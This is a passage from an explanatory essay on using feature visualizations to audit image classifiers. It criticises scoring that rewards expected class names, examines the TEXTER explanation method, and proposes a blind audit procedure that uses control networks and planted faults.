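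Even the success with lesions is limited, because the researchers knew which shapes to look for and judged the pictures themselves. Viewers who didn't know about the lesions might have described the honeycomb as a texture and not thought of round lesions. The researchers hope that other combinations of regularizers will make the third network's pictures easier to interpret. If they try many combinations and keep the clearest picture, it could show a familiar brain structure that the network doesn't use. They could check for this by training networks on randomly assigned labels, which leave no real sex difference to learn. If the same structure appeared in those networks' pictures, it would not be evidence of a sex difference.

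### Scores that reward the expected answer

Many papers score a picture by how well it matches the name of its class, which favors methods that hide faults. Suppose two methods each make ten pictures of the "cicada" output in the network with the fork fault. The first produces ten insects, and the second produces six insects and four forks. If the score is the share of pictures that people or CLIP recognize as cicadas, the first method gets 100% and the second gets 60%, although only the second reveals the fault.

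Görgün and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in their study with people. They write that, of their three tasks, the one that asks how well a picture fits a given word has the largest bias, because the word "already gives away" the answer. In their free-description task, they hid the word from viewers but still scored each description by its closeness to the class name, so a viewer who correctly described a fork would have lowered the method's score.

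A better measure is the share of viewers who name the trigger of a planted fault. Researchers could score the same pictures on this measure and on ordinary benchmarks, and see how often the rankings disagree. This would show whether the methods that score best on the benchmarks also work for audits.

### Letting a model describe the pictures

A newer method replaces the human viewer with a model. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, from December 2025, introduces TEXTER, which explains a classifier's prediction for a photograph in four steps:

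1. Find the six neurons that contributed most to the prediction. For vision transformers, use features from a sparse autoencoder instead.
2. Use MACO to make a picture that maximizes their combined activation.
3. Translate the classifier's activations for this picture into the representation used by CLIP, with a linear function learned from ImageNet photographs.
4. Compare the result with 130 candidate phrases and return the closest ones.

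For a photograph of a cat lying on cushions, an older method that used the whole photograph returned "cushions", while TEXTER returned "whisker spots". "Whisker spots" looks like a better explanation, but also a more predictable one. TEXTER chooses from 130 candidate phrases. A language model asked to describe the predicted class supplies 100 of them, and a second model that is given the photograph and the class name supplies the other 30. TEXTER can therefore report only what these models associate with the class or detect in the photograph. If the classifier relied on a faint watermark, TEXTER could report it only if one of the models had supplied it as a candidate.

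The paper's main scores, from CLIP and other measures, show how well the phrases match TEXTER's own pictures, not whether the pictures reveal anything an auditor doesn't expect. TEXTER chooses the phrases that best match these pictures, so it has an advantage over a method that chooses by the original photograph. For ResNet-50, TEXTER's CLIP score was 0.227, compared with 0.207 for the older method and 0.205 for phrases drawn at random from the list.

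In a different check, the classifier gave 92% of the pictures made directly from ResNet-50's neurons the same label as the original photographs. This check is less likely to reject unexpected pictures, because a picture of a fork would pass if the classifier labeled it "cicada". However, it doesn't test the words.

TextCAVs also translates between a classifier and CLIP, yet it found all four secret faults. It considered words related to any ImageNet class, not just the predicted class, and compared the network with a clean one. TEXTER's developers could make both changes. They could also test TEXTER on networks with planted faults and count how often the explanation includes the trigger when the class name alone would not suggest it.

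Replacing people with a model does not always give better results either. When Casper and colleagues gave CLIP the same multiple-choice questions as their participants, CLIP did worse.

### An audit that guards against expectation

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Choose several regularizers and their settings in advance, including a weak regularizer and a generative prior, and keep every picture.
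2. Make the same pictures for control networks. These should include one with random weights, one with a planted fault and, if possible, a clean network trained for the same task.
3. Remove the class names, shuffle the pictures and ask people who haven't seen the dataset examples to list everything they notice.
4. Write down predictions before running the network, such as "adding a fork to a photograph will raise the 'cicada' output more than adding a spoon".
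5. Test the predictions on new and edited photographs, then reveal which network each picture came from.

Suppose viewers mention forks in 8 of 20 pictures from the audited network and 1 of 20 from the clean one. If both networks were equally likely to produce forks, a difference at least this large in that direction would occur about 1% of the time. But viewers may mention hundreds of different things, and a few will differ this much by chance, so the fork is only a lead until the test on photographs confirms it.

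The following studies tested several of these steps separately, but none tested the whole procedure. Görgün and colleagues used blind descriptions, though only to see whether people recognized the expected class. The planted-fault benchmark compared several regularizers, and the competition showed that a clean network can help find secret faults. *Feature Accentuation* partly randomized a network as a control, and Augustin and colleagues confirmed faults on real photographs.

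They also did not test whether hiding the class name helps people find faults, though a small experiment would be enough. Researchers could show pictures from the network with the fork fault to two groups, tell only one group that the class is "cicada", and ask both to list what they see. If the informed group mentions forks less often, expectation affects what people notice. If both groups mention them equally often, auditors can leave the labels on, and any remaining bias must come from how researchers make and select the pictures.
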